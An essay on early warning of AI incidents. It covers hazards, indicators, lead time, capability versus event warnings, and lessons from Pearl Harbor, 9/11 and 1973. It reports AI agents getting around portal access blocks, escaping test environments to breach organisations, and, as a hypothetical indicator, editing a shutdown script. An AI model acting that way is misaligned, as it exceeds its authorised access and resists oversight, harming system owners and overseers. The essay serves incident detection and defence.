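# Early warning of AI incidents from several independent signals

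## What an early-warning system does

An early-warning system is a set of instruments, people and rules for detecting that harm is coming or has just begun, and for warning someone who can still act. Weather services run such systems for tornadoes, health ministries for disease outbreaks and armed forces for surprise attacks. The definition in *Early warning system*, a terminology entry by the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), covers more than detection. Its four elements are knowledge of the risks, monitoring and forecasting, communication of the warning by an official source, and preparedness to respond.

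An early warning is a judgment that harm is coming or beginning, delivered while there is still time to prevent or reduce it. For artificial intelligence (AI), the warning may concern what a system can do or what it is already doing. Developers test their models before release, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that systems in use can fail in ways those tests did not cover. Many of these systems now work as agents, programs that search the web, write code and operate other software with little supervision.

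### Incidents, hazards and signs

Much of the vocabulary for the harm comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to actual harm. The harm may be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" such harm, including a near miss, which could have caused harm but did not. For example, an agent that wipes a hospital's appointment records causes an incident, but if a nurse stops it just before it deletes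 them, the event is a hazard.

The boundary between hazards and incidents matters because a hazard still leaves time to prevent harm. Sidhu and colleagues observe that most policy definitions of an incident, including the one in the European Union's AI Act, require harm to have already happened. Anyone who collects only events that fit those definitions will learn of them too late to prevent that harm.

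The standard terms for signs that come before harm are older and come from the military. Cynthia Grabo, who specialised in strategic warning for the US government from 1949 to 1980, defines an indicator in *Anticipating Surprise* (2002) as a step that an adversary should or may take in preparing for hostilities. Analysts therefore put such steps on a list of things to watch. An indication is information that the adversary is taking one of these steps. It can be almost anything, including a call-up of reservists, a photograph or the absence of something normal. The same terms work for dangers with no adversary. An indicator is then anything one would expect to see if a given danger were developing, and an indication is an observation that matches it.

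The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies the distinction to AI, listing seven indicators that a system is slipping out of its operators' control. One indicator is self-preserving behaviour, such as acting to avoid shutdown. A specific log of an agent editing the script meant to stop it would be an indication. Writing the list beforehand makes it harder for people to dismiss such a log as meaningless when it turns up.

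A hit is a signal that fires when the danger is real, and a false alarm is one that fires when there is no danger. The hit rate is the share of real dangers for which the signal fires, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless periods or cases in which it fires. The "false alarm ratio" used by weather forecasters is a different measure. In *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service*, which covers US tornado warnings and was done for the Commerce Department's inspector general, Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025) give the official ratio as the share of warnings that no tornado follows. The National Weather Service's goal is to keep it at or below 71%.

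A warning system can have a low false-alarm rate even when most of its warnings are false. In an invented district with 10 tornado days and 1,000 days without one, forecasters issue a warning on 7 of the 10 and on 17 of the 1,000. Their hit rate is 70% and their false-alarm rate is 1.7%, yet 17 of their 24 warnings, or 71%, are false. The 1.7% and 71% differ so much because harmless days far outnumber dangerous ones. Severe harms from AI are rare too, so anyone who reads a false-alarm figure for an AI monitor needs to know whether it is the share of harmless cases that triggered a warning or the share of warnings that were false.

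Lead time is the time between a warning and the harm it concerns. A system can have a high hit rate but no lead time.

### From a sign to an action

Every warning follows the same steps. Something observable happens, and a sensor or a person records it. Someone interprets the record and tells a decision-maker, who acts.

With AI, even recording the signals can be difficult, because they are scattered among developers, cloud providers and the companies that build products on top of a model. Sidhu and colleagues stress that no single actor can see all of them. Automated monitors also have gaps. In an analysis of incidents in generative-AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the cases. Where monitors do work, they produce many alerts, and somebody has to triage them by separating the real ones from the noise and ranking them by severity.

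Interpreting alerts takes more than counting them. Grabo compares a list of indications to courtroom testimony, which may be voluminous and still fail to persuade the jury. Even an analyst who has drawn the right conclusion still has to pass it on, because, as Grabo writes, "warning does not exist until it has been conveyed to the policymaker". The last part, which UNDRR calls preparedness, has to be in place before the message arrives.

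If one stage of an early-warning system fails, the whole system fails. Public health has unusually clear figures on this, because many countries now time each stage of their outbreak response against a common target called 7-1-7. The target is to detect an outbreak within 7 days of its emergence, notify the authorities within 1 day, and complete the early response within another 7 days. Its aim is to limit harm that has already begun. Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, applied the target to 1,435 events in Thailand. Health workers detected 85% of the events in time, notified the authorities of 73% in time and responded to 83% in time, but they met all three limits for only 50%.

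If lateness at one stage had no bearing on lateness at another, about 52% (0.85 × 0.73 × 0.83) would be expected to pass all three, so the drop needs no special explanation. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics for effective detection* reports similar results for Cambodia, with 62%, 88% and 86% on time at the three stages and 48% on time at all three. Strong performance at later stages cannot make up for late detection. For the diseases that Thai law classes as dangerous, notification was on time in 95% of cases and response in 99%, but detection was on time in only 71%, so at most 71% could have met the full target.

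### A budget of twenty days

Delay is a little less serious than outright failure, because time saved at one link can make up for time lost at another. Together, the links can take no longer than the time between the first sign and the harm. Suppose an AI company's logs contain the first visible sign of an attack 20 days before the attack does any damage. If the company reviews those logs once a week, the sign may go unseen for as long as 7 of those days.

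| Step | Longest delay (days) | Days left before the harm |
|---|---|---|
| First visible sign | 0 | 20 |
| Weekly review | 7 | 13 |
| Triage | 5 | 8 |
| Notifying the decision-maker | 2 | 6 |
| Response | 4 | 2 |

The decision-maker receives the warning with a lead time of 6 days before the incident. The response takes 4 days, so the warning works with 2 days to spare. The delays, including the response, total 18 days.

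In general, the margin is *S* − (*r* + *t* + *n* + *a*), where *S* is the number of days from the first sign to the harm, and *r*, *t*, *n* and *a* are the delays for review, triage, notification and action. The warning succeeds if the margin is zero or more. Cutting a day from any delay adds a day to the margin, so a company that wants more room can start with whatever is easiest to speed up, which may well be the review schedule rather than the emergency team.

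Infrequent reviews can also be enough on their own to make a warning late. Suppose the company in the example reviews its logs every 30 days instead of every 7. The other three steps still take 11 days, so the warning arrives in time only if the review happens within 9 days of the sign appearing. If the sign is equally likely to appear at any point in the cycle, that happens in 9 cases out of 30. *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide for chemical plants and other major hazards from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, likewise warns that the intervals between audits can be too long to catch rapid change.

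If the first signal is instead a customer's report filed 3 days after the damage, *S* falls from 20 to −3, and with the same delays the margin is −21 days. The company might respond by hiring a night shift, automating triage and sending such reports straight to the chief executive. Even if these changes cut every delay to zero, the margin would still be −3 days. Delays cannot be negative, so the margin can never exceed *S*, however fast the company responds.

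Something similar happened in Australia in 2026. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent that the company's researchers had set to look up public spending on medicines got around the blocks on a government Medicare statistics portal and reached files that were not public. The government's systems did not detect the breach, and the prime minister promised that an investigation would examine why, according to the Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI found the breach during a review of misaligned activity by its models, on 11 August according to TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable*. On 10 September it emailed the agency at a public mailbox that staff checked once a day. A minister admitted that the mailbox was prone to hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The agency informed the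 national cyber-security authorities five days after the email.

Most of the anger was about the 30 days between discovery and email. OpenAI attributed that delay to "validating and investigating the facts", in a statement quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The anger was fair, but the 54 days before the discovery, when nobody had noticed anything, were a longer delay. Even if OpenAI had telephoned the prime minister within an hour of the discovery on 11 August, the news would have been 54 days old. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had opened patient records, so the lateness seems to have done little harm this time.

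A late report can still be useful because harm often continues or comes back, and the report may warn later victims before they are harmed. Bewley and colleagues describe a tornado near Dallas in December 2022 that stayed on the ground for 16 minutes. Forecasters issued the warning 7 minutes after it touched down. The lead time was zero when measured from touchdown, but it averaged 2.65 minutes over the whole track because people farther along got some notice. A late report can likewise help when an AI agent is working its way through a series of targets, but not when the harm is sudden and complete.

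### Leading and lagging indicators

Safety engineers call a measure that changes before harm occurs a leading indicator, and one that changes only after something has gone wrong a lagging indicator. The Health and Safety Executive ties both to particular safeguards. Its leading indicators come from routine checks that people are carrying out essential tasks as intended, and its lagging indicators come from incidents that reveal a safeguard has failed. For a pressure valve, the share of inspections done on schedule would be a leading indicator, and the number of leaks would be a lagging one. An AI company might use the share of its agents' activity covered by at least one monitor as a leading indicator, and the number of break-ins it has discovered as a lagging one. The Executive calls learning of a weakness through a major incident "too late and too costly", and recommends one indicator of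 each type for every critical safeguard.

Many organisations still learn that way. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety*, quotes the Baker panel, which examined safety at the oil company BP and thought it "ill-advised" to rely mainly on lagging indicators. Hopkins cautions that the panel sometimes confused whether an indicator is early with whether it concerns the right danger. Figures on slips and falls, for example, don't help predict an explosion, however early they are.

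Whether an indicator leads or lags also depends on the harm in question. A near miss lags behind the safeguard failure that allowed it, but it can come well before the accident in which the next safeguard fails too. High-risk industries therefore collect near misses systematically. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. Clearly lagging indicators are more available for AI, such as the OECD's public incident monitor, which draws on news reports. The monitor processes events that are one to four days old, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

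An organisation that waits for a single report after the damage has two problems. The report may never come or may be wrong, and more signals help with that if their errors do not share a source. The report may also come too late to be useful, even if it is right, and more signals of the same sort do not help with that. Ten customers who complain on the third day after an attack make the company surer than one customer would, but only a signal from before the attack could warn it earlier.

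Early signs tend to be ambiguous, so people who want certainty tend to rely on later ones. *The fallacy of unambiguous warning*, an article from the US Army War College, opens with a planning session in which officers tried to define an unmistakable indicator of approaching war. Whenever someone proposed a definition, others objected, and they were still arguing after more than 90 minutes. Grabo thought such certainty was impossible, because a warning is a hypothesis that nobody can confirm until it is too late.

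Early signs are also easy to lose. Grabo noticed that new indications often become less frequent shortly before a surprise attack, sometimes ten days or two weeks ahead. An analyst who reads only the newest reports may then conclude that the danger is passing. In the twenty-day example, the log entry from the first day might be the only sign. If the reviewer who finds it on day 7 dismisses it, and nothing new turns up by day 14, the second review will look reassuring.

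## Warning of a capability and warning of an event

In the twenty-day example, the first log entry was a sign of an attack that had already begun. A company can get an earlier warning if it learns that its model could carry out such an attack, whether or not anyone has thought of trying. This is a capability warning, a warning that an AI system, or someone using it, can do something dangerous now or will soon be able to. An event warning is a warning that someone or something is preparing or committing a particular harmful act, or has just committed it.

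Armies have long argued about this difference. An old military rule, which Grabo discusses at length, holds that intelligence officers should estimate what an enemy can do, not what it intends. Some go further and hold that nobody can judge intentions at all. The rule comes from the needs of commanders in the field, and Grabo thinks it is right for them. Preparing for everything the enemy can do may waste some effort, but a commander who prepares only for what they expect can lose the battle by guessing wrong.

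### Korea in 1950

Her example of what happens when commanders ignore the rule is the Chinese intervention in Korea. In autumn 1950, American and allied troops under General Douglas MacArthur were advancing through North Korea towards the Yalu, the river on the Chinese border. On 3 October Chinese officials told the Indian ambassador in Beijing that China would send forces if those troops crossed the 38th parallel, the line between North and South. When MacArthur met President Truman on Wake Island on 15 October, both brought assessments that China was unlikely to intervene.

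The allies first detected Chinese troops in Korea around 26 October, and by November they held Chinese prisoners. Analysts had also seen a large buildup across the border in Manchuria. On 15 November the intelligence committee in Washington judged a major intervention likely, though it could have said so more plainly. The Chinese offensive began on 26 November.

By those dates the committee's judgment had a lead time of 11 days, and Chinese soldiers had been in Korea for a month. Nobody ordered a halt to the advance or prepared defences. Grabo directly attributes the near disaster that followed to a breach of the rule, in which the allied command presumed that China did not intend to fight and so disregarded its ability to do so.

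Even so, she has two objections to applying the rule everywhere. One is that capabilities are hard to measure too. Chinese deployments to Manchuria were probably at least double what most analysts estimated at the time, and in the 1950s American intelligence considerably overestimated the Soviet missile force. Sometimes intentions are easier to judge. During the Vietnam War, the North plainly meant to move enough supplies through Laos to keep its units in the South fighting, but analysts had great trouble estimating how much was getting through.

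Her other objection is that leaders need to know what is going to happen. After a surprise attack, politicians complain that nobody told them it was coming, and rarely that someone misjudged the enemy's strength. Reminding them that they knew an attack was possible does not help much.

Grabo's solution is to treat capability as evidence of intent. States don't usually pay for a large buildup of forces that they never expect to use. In the spring of 1944, the German high command could infer from the Allied buildup in Britain alone that the Allies meant to invade.

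### From armies to AI models

The growth of an AI capability is weak evidence that anyone intends to use it for harm. Massing an army on a border suggests an intent to attack because it is expensive and has few other uses. But a developer that trains a model to find and repair software faults also gets a model that is better at finding faults to exploit, even if nobody at the company wants to attack anything.

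The same inference works when somebody builds a tool for a particular target. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) is a US government warning about the small industrial computers that control machinery in factories and waterworks. Intruders were using AI to write scripts that could read and change these computers' memory, and were disguising the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. Like Grabo's analysts, the agencies inferred a purpose from the preparations, concluding that the intruders were probably getting ready to disrupt critical infrastructure.

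The old military rule of planning for what an enemy can do, rather than what it intends to do, suits AI better than it suited armies in one respect. A good spy might discover a single enemy's plans, but no one can learn the intentions of every user of a model that may have millions.

Her objections also apply to AI. In April 2026, two British ministers told business leaders in *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) that AI's abilities in cyberattack were growing faster than experts had expected. The government's AI Security Institute had just tested Anthropic's Mythos model and estimated that such capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. Analysts had underestimated this buildup too. A hospital director who reads such a letter still doesn't know whether anyone is going to attack the hospital.

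### The two warnings compared

| | Capability warning | Event warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A model, or someone using it, can now or soon do a dangerous thing | Someone or something is preparing or carrying out a particular harmful act, or has just done so |
| Evidence | Capability tests, trends across models, researchers' demonstrations | Logs, intruders' tools, unusual network traffic, victims' reports |
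| Typical lead time | Months, sometimes years | Weeks at best, often hours or nothing |
| What would show it false | Skilled testers try hard and the model still cannot do it, or the original test proves faulty | Investigators find a harmless explanation for the activity |
| Action it justifies | Safeguards, withheld or restricted release, hardened defences | Containment, notification, rescue |

The lead times are rough, and the row on what would show a warning false is the easiest to get wrong. A quiet year does not refute a capability warning, because the model may be able to do something that nobody has yet tried. A quiet year does not always refute an event warning either. The Telegraph India's *Five Eyes rings AI cyber war alarm* reports that in May 2026 Google discovered that criminals had used AI to develop an attack on a widely available administration tool, exploiting a previously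 unknown flaw to get past its two-factor login. The criminals planned to use the attack on a mass scale, and Google thought its discovery might have prevented that. If it did, the warning was correct even though no attack took place.

A warning of an event need not include a date. Grabo insists that strategic warning, the early kind that leaves time for decisions, is a forecast that an attack is probable, not that it is imminent. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had been waiting at the border since early May. Around 1 August, American intelligence judged the invasion force ready. When the Soviet and Czechoslovak leaders reached a shaky political agreement, analysts began to stress the danger less, although the force was still in place and growing. It crossed the border on the night of 20 August.

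Davis (2003), writing for the CIA's school of analysis, argues for early warnings that lead to general preparation, because nobody can count on a timely warning of an event. A homeowner cannot know when a burglar will come, but lights, locks and an alarm reduce the damage. Davis cites scholars who think that a prepared government with no warning of a specific attack will limit the damage better than an unprepared government that has been warned. The drawback is that the homeowner pays for the locks without knowing whether a burglar will ever come.

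### Between the capability and the event

A dangerous capability leads to harm only if somebody has access to the model, the target is vulnerable, and either a user wants to do harm with the model or the model itself tends to act harmfully.

Suppose 1,000 people have access to a model that can break into any industrial controller with out-of-date software. One in 200 of them would try it, each on a single plant picked at random, and 40% of plants have out-of-date controllers. The expected number of break-ins is 1,000 × 1/200 × 0.4, or 2. This number can fall even if the model's capability stays the same. If the developer restricts access to 100 people who are no more trustworthy than the rest, it falls to 0.2. If the plants instead update their software until only 10% are vulnerable, it falls to 0.5. If both happen, it falls to 0.05.

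Real intruders, though, look for exposed controllers instead of picking plants at random. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA describe them using internet scanning services to do this. With such a service, all five attackers in the example could find a vulnerable plant whether 40% of plants were vulnerable or 10%, so there would be five break-ins either way. Updating would still protect the plants that did it, but the total number of break-ins might not fall until very few vulnerable plants were left.

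Restricting outside access does not reduce a model's harmful tendencies. If a developer's own agents break into a system once in every million tasks, and its staff run two million tasks a month, the company can expect two break-ins a month even with no customers.

In June 2026, alarm about AI's ability to find and exploit software flaws led the US government to ban Anthropic from offering its Mythos and Fable models to foreign users, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Anthropic could not easily tell which users the ban covered, so on 12 June it withdrew both models from everyone, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* (2026). Those who lost access included the cybersecurity testers to whom Anthropic had given Mythos 5 early. Withholding a model can therefore keep it from defenders as well, which is a drawback if attackers have something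 nearly as good.

### "Not years, it is months"

Ten days later, on 22 June, the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued their own capability warning. They expected that within months, not years, the most advanced models would exceed what industry was planning for and transform both attack and defence.

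They asked leaders of organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet, install security updates faster, deal with systems that no longer get updates, tighten control over who can log in, and rehearse for a breach. They acknowledged that none of this was new, and they set no deadlines. Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026) found that the statement gave few details and mostly restated core advice.

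It is a little unfair to criticize a capability warning for not naming a target, since the people issuing it don't know who the target will be, and basic precautions help against most attackers. The lack of a deadline is harder to excuse, because a waterworks manager who installs updates within 30 days cannot tell from the statement whether that is now too slow. Reuters reported that CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency and one of the signatories, had separately given federal managers a deadline they can check their work against. Citing AI, it cut the time federal bodies have to fix serious flaws to three days.

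OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies signed the open letter of 27 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). In the letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the signatories predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated "in the coming months". They asked for more than the agencies had. They asked every organisation to treat cyber defence as an incident that takes precedence over everything except critical business operations, governments to pay for the defence of essential services that could not afford it, and AI developers to give defenders models, money and training.

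TechInformed noted that the letter contained no deadlines or binding commitments. This is more awkward for the AI developers than for the other signatories, because the developers decide who gets their models. They called for "responsible model access" but named no capability that would lead them to withhold a model.

Of these capability warnings, the April letter from Kendall and Jarvis came closest to giving a date. It said that boards that had not recently discussed cyber risk should do so at their next meeting. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects that by 2028 attackers will probably be using AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure. That forecast is much easier to check than the June statement's "months", because the June signatories did not say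 how many months they meant or what would count as fulfilling the prediction.

The 19 August warning about Siemens controllers was an event warning that a plant engineer could act on the same day. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA named the product lines under threat and the industries most targeted, but did not predict when an attack would come. They described network traffic that might indicate an intruder and told owners to inventory their controllers immediately.

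### Waiting for the attack

A manager who receives a capability warning can reasonably delay some measures until there are signs of an actual attack. But any measure that takes longer than the lead time of an event warning has to start in response to the capability warning to be ready in time. Suppose event warnings usually arrive 10 days before the damage. Disconnecting a controller from the internet takes a day, so that can wait for an event warning if disconnecting it now would be very disruptive. Replacing old controllers throughout the plant takes 200 days, so a manager who waits for an event warning will finish about 190 days after the damage.

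The slow measures also tend to be expensive, which makes them easy to put off. Davis reviewed the public record of the months before the 11 September 2001 attacks and concluded that intelligence agencies had warned of a major al-Qaeda attack inside the United States, and that many of the responsible officials had received and believed the warning. Studies had already recommended tougher passenger screening and closer cooperation between agencies, but the government did not take measures in proportion to the threat. Some observers attributed this to the cost and inconvenience.

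Not every capability warning deserves an all-out response. In her 1987 monograph *Warning Intelligence*, Grabo argues that analysts who always present the worst case would soon lose all credibility. But she thinks even a low probability justifies precautions if the harm would be great. She believes the navy would probably have dispersed its fleet if anyone had put the chance of a Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor at even 10% in early December 1941. Dispersing ships is a small burden compared with losing them. Updating software is similarly easy to justify, since it also stops attackers who have no AI. Withdrawing a model that defenders rely on is a harder choice and needs better evidence.

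### Repeating the warning

British businesses heard about the AI threat from ministers in April, from the Five Eyes agencies in June and from technology companies in August. Some were probably already tired of the subject by April. When the National Cyber Security Centre published its annual review in 2025, the law firm Slaughter and May titled its commentary *Same Warnings. Same Threats. Bigger Consequences* and said readers could be forgiven for feeling fatigued.

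Grabo describes how this led analysts to drop a correct warning. In the first week of October 1969, American analysts forecast a major North Vietnamese offensive in northern Laos, and they repeated the forecast for eight weeks in a row. They then dropped it, though they still believed it, because their readers had begun to question an offensive that had not come. The readers had no current warning until mid-January, when new evidence of preparations led the analysts to renew it. The offensive began in mid-February.

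Capability warnings are especially prone to this. An army eventually attacks or withdraws, but a model that can break into a waterworks this month can still do it next month, so there is never an obvious time to stop warning. Stopping anyway does not solve the problem, as Laos shows. It is better to address the continuing danger with a rule that people follow without repeated warnings, such as CISA's three-day limit, and to issue a new warning when something has changed.

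The warnings about industrial controllers came closer to this. According to Siemens, the US agencies updated an existing advisory on 28 July to name the S7-1200 as a target, then issued the separate advisory on the whole S7 series on 19 August. An engineer with an S7-1200 learned from the July update that the controller was a target. The ministers' letter in April also included new information, the shorter doubling time. The June statement repeated the alarm without a comparable figure.

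### When a capability test causes a break-in

Capability tests are supposed to take place in closed environments, where a model that succeeds harms nobody. Crellin (2026), in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*, reported that by the time of the August letter, AI models had escaped from test environments and breached several organisations. The letter's signatories wrote of attacks in the coming months, but OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. OpenAI published its full report on the break-in the day before the letter came out.

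Suppose a tester finds in the logs that the model has broken into a stranger's server. This is an unusually strong capability warning because it shows that the model can break into a real server, which a success against a mock server would leave in some doubt. It is also an event warning for the server's owner, though the lead time may already be zero.

How much we can infer from the log about the model's own tendencies depends on what the testers asked it to do. If they told it to break into a mock server and a configuration error pointed it at a real one, the testers supplied the motive. If it abandoned its task to attack the server, the tendency came from the model, and withholding the model from customers will not remove the danger.

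The two warnings have different recipients and deadlines. The server's owner needs to know within hours which machine the model entered and when, even if nobody can yet explain how it got out. The people who decide whether to release the model can wait longer, but they need that explanation. A tester who files the log as a test result may inform those decision-makers and forget the owner. A security team that treats it only as an incident may stop the agent, phone the owner and close the case without telling the decision-makers what the model can do. OpenAI spent 30 days checking before it told the Australian government about the Medicare breach. That was much too slow for telling the owner of a breached system, though it might have been a sensible pace for a report on a model's abilities.

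If both messages get through, senior managers may mistake the test report and the incident report for two independent pieces of evidence. Both come from the same log, so if the tester has misread it, both are wrong.

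## What intelligence failures show about warning

Government commissions have investigated some missed warnings by questioning the people involved, opening secret files and working out who knew what on which day. In Korea in 1950, the allied command had the evidence and misjudged it. In other cases, nobody had all the evidence, or everyone interpreted it through the same wrong theory. One Soviet programme had the opposite problem and kept finding signs of an attack that nobody was planning.

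### Pearl Harbor: signals and noise

On 7 December 1941, Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii and killed more than 2,400 people. That February, Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet, had written to Washington that a surprise attack on the harbour was possible. In March, two air commanders in Hawaii had estimated that an air attack might come without notice from American intelligence. In the terms used for AI, the defenders had a capability warning about nine months ahead.

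The commanders in Hawaii had no warning of the attack on Pearl Harbor itself, although pieces of one existed. *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (Central Intelligence Group, 1946), a study of the congressional investigation, and *Advancement of Rear Admiral Kimmel and Major General Short* (Dorn, 1995), a later Pentagon review, describe who held those pieces. General Walter Short commanded the army in Hawaii, which had to defend the fleet in port. Much of Washington's information came from Magic, the secret operation that decoded Japanese diplomatic messages.

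| Date (1941) | Sign | Who had it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November | Tokyo asks its Honolulu consulate to report on ships in harbour at least twice a week, in great secrecy | Washington, which translated it on 3 December | Did not tell Hawaii |
| 27 November | Washington warns that war may be near and names targets in South-East Asia | Kimmel and Short | Expected an attack far to the west |
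| 1–2 December | The Japanese navy changes its radio call signs five months early, and American intelligence cannot locate four aircraft carriers | Kimmel | Assumed the carriers were near Japan, and did not tell Short they were missing |
| Early December | Tokyo orders consulates to destroy their codes | Washington and Kimmel | Kimmel did not take it to mean war |
| 6 December | The FBI transcribes a call in which someone in Japan asks about aircraft, searchlights and ships in Hawaii | Short, and navy intelligence | Short dismissed it, and the navy set it aside for linguists |
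| 7 December, 7:02 a.m. | Radar detects aircraft about 130 miles away | The lieutenant on duty | Took them for American bombers and did not radio them to check |

Tokyo sent its request for ship reports 22 days before the attack on Pearl Harbor. Washington had too few translators, so nobody there could read the message for 18 days, which left four days to tell Hawaii.

The commanders who received warnings each relied on someone else to act on them. Short assumed that the navy was flying long-range patrols, and Kimmel assumed that the army would put its radar, guns and fighters on alert. Washington had ordered Short to carry out reconnaissance, but he replied with a plan to prevent sabotage, and apparently nobody in the War Department noticed the omission.

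The best-known explanation of the surprise at Pearl Harbor is Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*. The CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor* recounts her view that the United States had never before had such a complete intelligence picture of an enemy. But the signals (information that pointed to the real danger) were mixed with much more noise (information that was irrelevant or pointed elsewhere). Washington was also receiving a flood of reports from Europe. No single person or agency had all the signals at once. The few officials who saw Magic messages read them briefly, could not reread them, and assumed that all the other readers had drawn the same conclusion. There had also been earlier alerts in June, July and October.

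The congressional committee was less forgiving and thought that Kimmel and Short had enough information to make a correct estimate. Much of both views can be right, because they concern different decisions. The warning of 27 November justified less demanding precautions, such as keeping ammunition next to the army's anti-aircraft guns instead of some distance away, even though nobody had enough evidence to predict an air attack on Hawaii that Sunday. Dorn takes roughly this position. He argues that Kimmel could have used cruisers and destroyers as lookouts, and that better choices could have reduced the losses, though they might not have prevented the attack.

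Even a correct reading of the radar would have come too late for most of the army's fighters. They were on four hours' notice and the attack was less than an hour away, so they would have been ready about three hours after it began. The ships' gunners could have used the time, since they were firing within five minutes of the start of the attack.

### September 11: two agencies

The United States created the CIA in 1947, partly to prevent another Pearl Harbor by bringing intelligence together. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001, found that agencies had still not combined important signs.

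In January 2000 the CIA followed a suspected al-Qaeda operative, Khalid al-Mihdhar, to a meeting in Malaysia and learned that he had an American visa. In March it learned that one of his companions, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. The CIA did not ask for the two men to be put on the government's watchlist until late August 2001, about 17 months later, when both were already in the country. The FBI started looking for Mihdhar, but headquarters marked the request as routine, which gave its New York office 30 days to act on it. About two weeks later, Mihdhar and Hazmi helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

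The FBI had its own warning sign. On 10 July 2001 Kenneth Williams, an agent in Phoenix, Arizona, sent a memo to headquarters and colleagues in New York about the number of suspicious people training at flight schools. He raised the possibility that Osama bin Laden was sending them, and suggested that the FBI contact flight schools nationwide and look into their students' visas. No manager at headquarters saw the memo before the attacks, and the New York office took no action.

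In both cases, the failure was in passing the information on. The watchlisting failure was probably more serious, because it concerned two named men who had lived in San Diego under their own names. Williams's memo named none of the hijackers, and the Commission did not believe that acting on it would have uncovered the plot. But doing so might have made the FBI take the case of Zacarias Moussaoui more seriously. Agents in Minnesota had arrested Moussaoui, a flight student, in August after his behaviour alarmed his instructors.

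Historians also disagree about how receptive the government was. Davis thought many officials had believed the general warnings about al-Qaeda. Ikani (2025) draws on other research in *Beyond the Binary* to argue that the warnings made little impression on leaders whose security policy centred on missile defence. On either account, sharing the two men's names would have given the FBI more time to find them but would not have changed the government's priorities.

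### Israel in 1973 and 2023: the wrong theory

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, whose intelligence service had seen many of the preparations. The problem was an assumption analysts called the Concept, that Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles to deter Israel from hitting back deep inside Egypt. *The fallacy of unambiguous warning* describes how the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, therefore watched Egypt's airfields and believed its air force could not be ready before winter. But Egypt had changed its plan and now meant to send ground forces across the Suez Canal without first bombing Israeli airfields.

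Egypt also made its preparations look normal. Its army had held yearly exercises near the canal since the late 1960s, so Israeli analysts expected troops to gather there. Shortly before the war Egypt called up reservists, supposedly for the exercise, and on 4 October it announced that it was releasing 20,000 of them.

Israel's leaders thought they could accept some doubt because they expected 48 hours' warning, enough to mobilise their reserves. They hoped to get it partly from Ashraf Marwan, who was a son-in-law of Egypt's former president Nasser and worked for Nasser's successor, Anwar Sadat. Late on 5 October, in London, Marwan told the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that war would start the next day. The news reached Israel in the early hours of 6 October, about 10 hours before the attack began at about two in the afternoon.

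Marwan had also supplied documents that helped to persuade Israel of the Concept. Israel therefore relied on one man for its reasons to think war unlikely and for much of its hope of a last-minute warning if that was wrong. Engineers call this a risk of common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several apparently separate signals fail together. Zeira later accused Marwan of being a double agent. The Israeli historian Uri Bar-Joseph rejects this and regards the warning as genuine, but relying so heavily on one source was dangerous whether or not the accusation was true.

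Bar-Joseph also describes secret listening devices that could intercept Egyptian communications. He argues that Zeira kept them switched off for fear that Egypt would find them, while his superiors believed they were on. If he is right, Israel's leaders were reassured by a lack of warnings from devices that were switched off.

A false alarm in May 1973 had made things worse. Betts (1978) reports in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that Israeli commanders had thought an attack more likely then than they did in October. David Elazar, the chief of staff, had taken the danger seriously. When no attack came, he lost credibility with his colleagues, and in October he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. Mobilising was also expensive, and Ikani notes that Israeli leaders feared it might encourage Egypt and Syria to prepare for war.

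After the war, an Israeli commission recommended giving analysts more room to dissent. Fifty years later, on 7 October 2023, Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza, killing about 1,200 people and taking about 250 hostages. Israeli intelligence had obtained Hamas's attack plan more than a year earlier and called it Jericho Wall, but officials had dismissed it as "aspirational".

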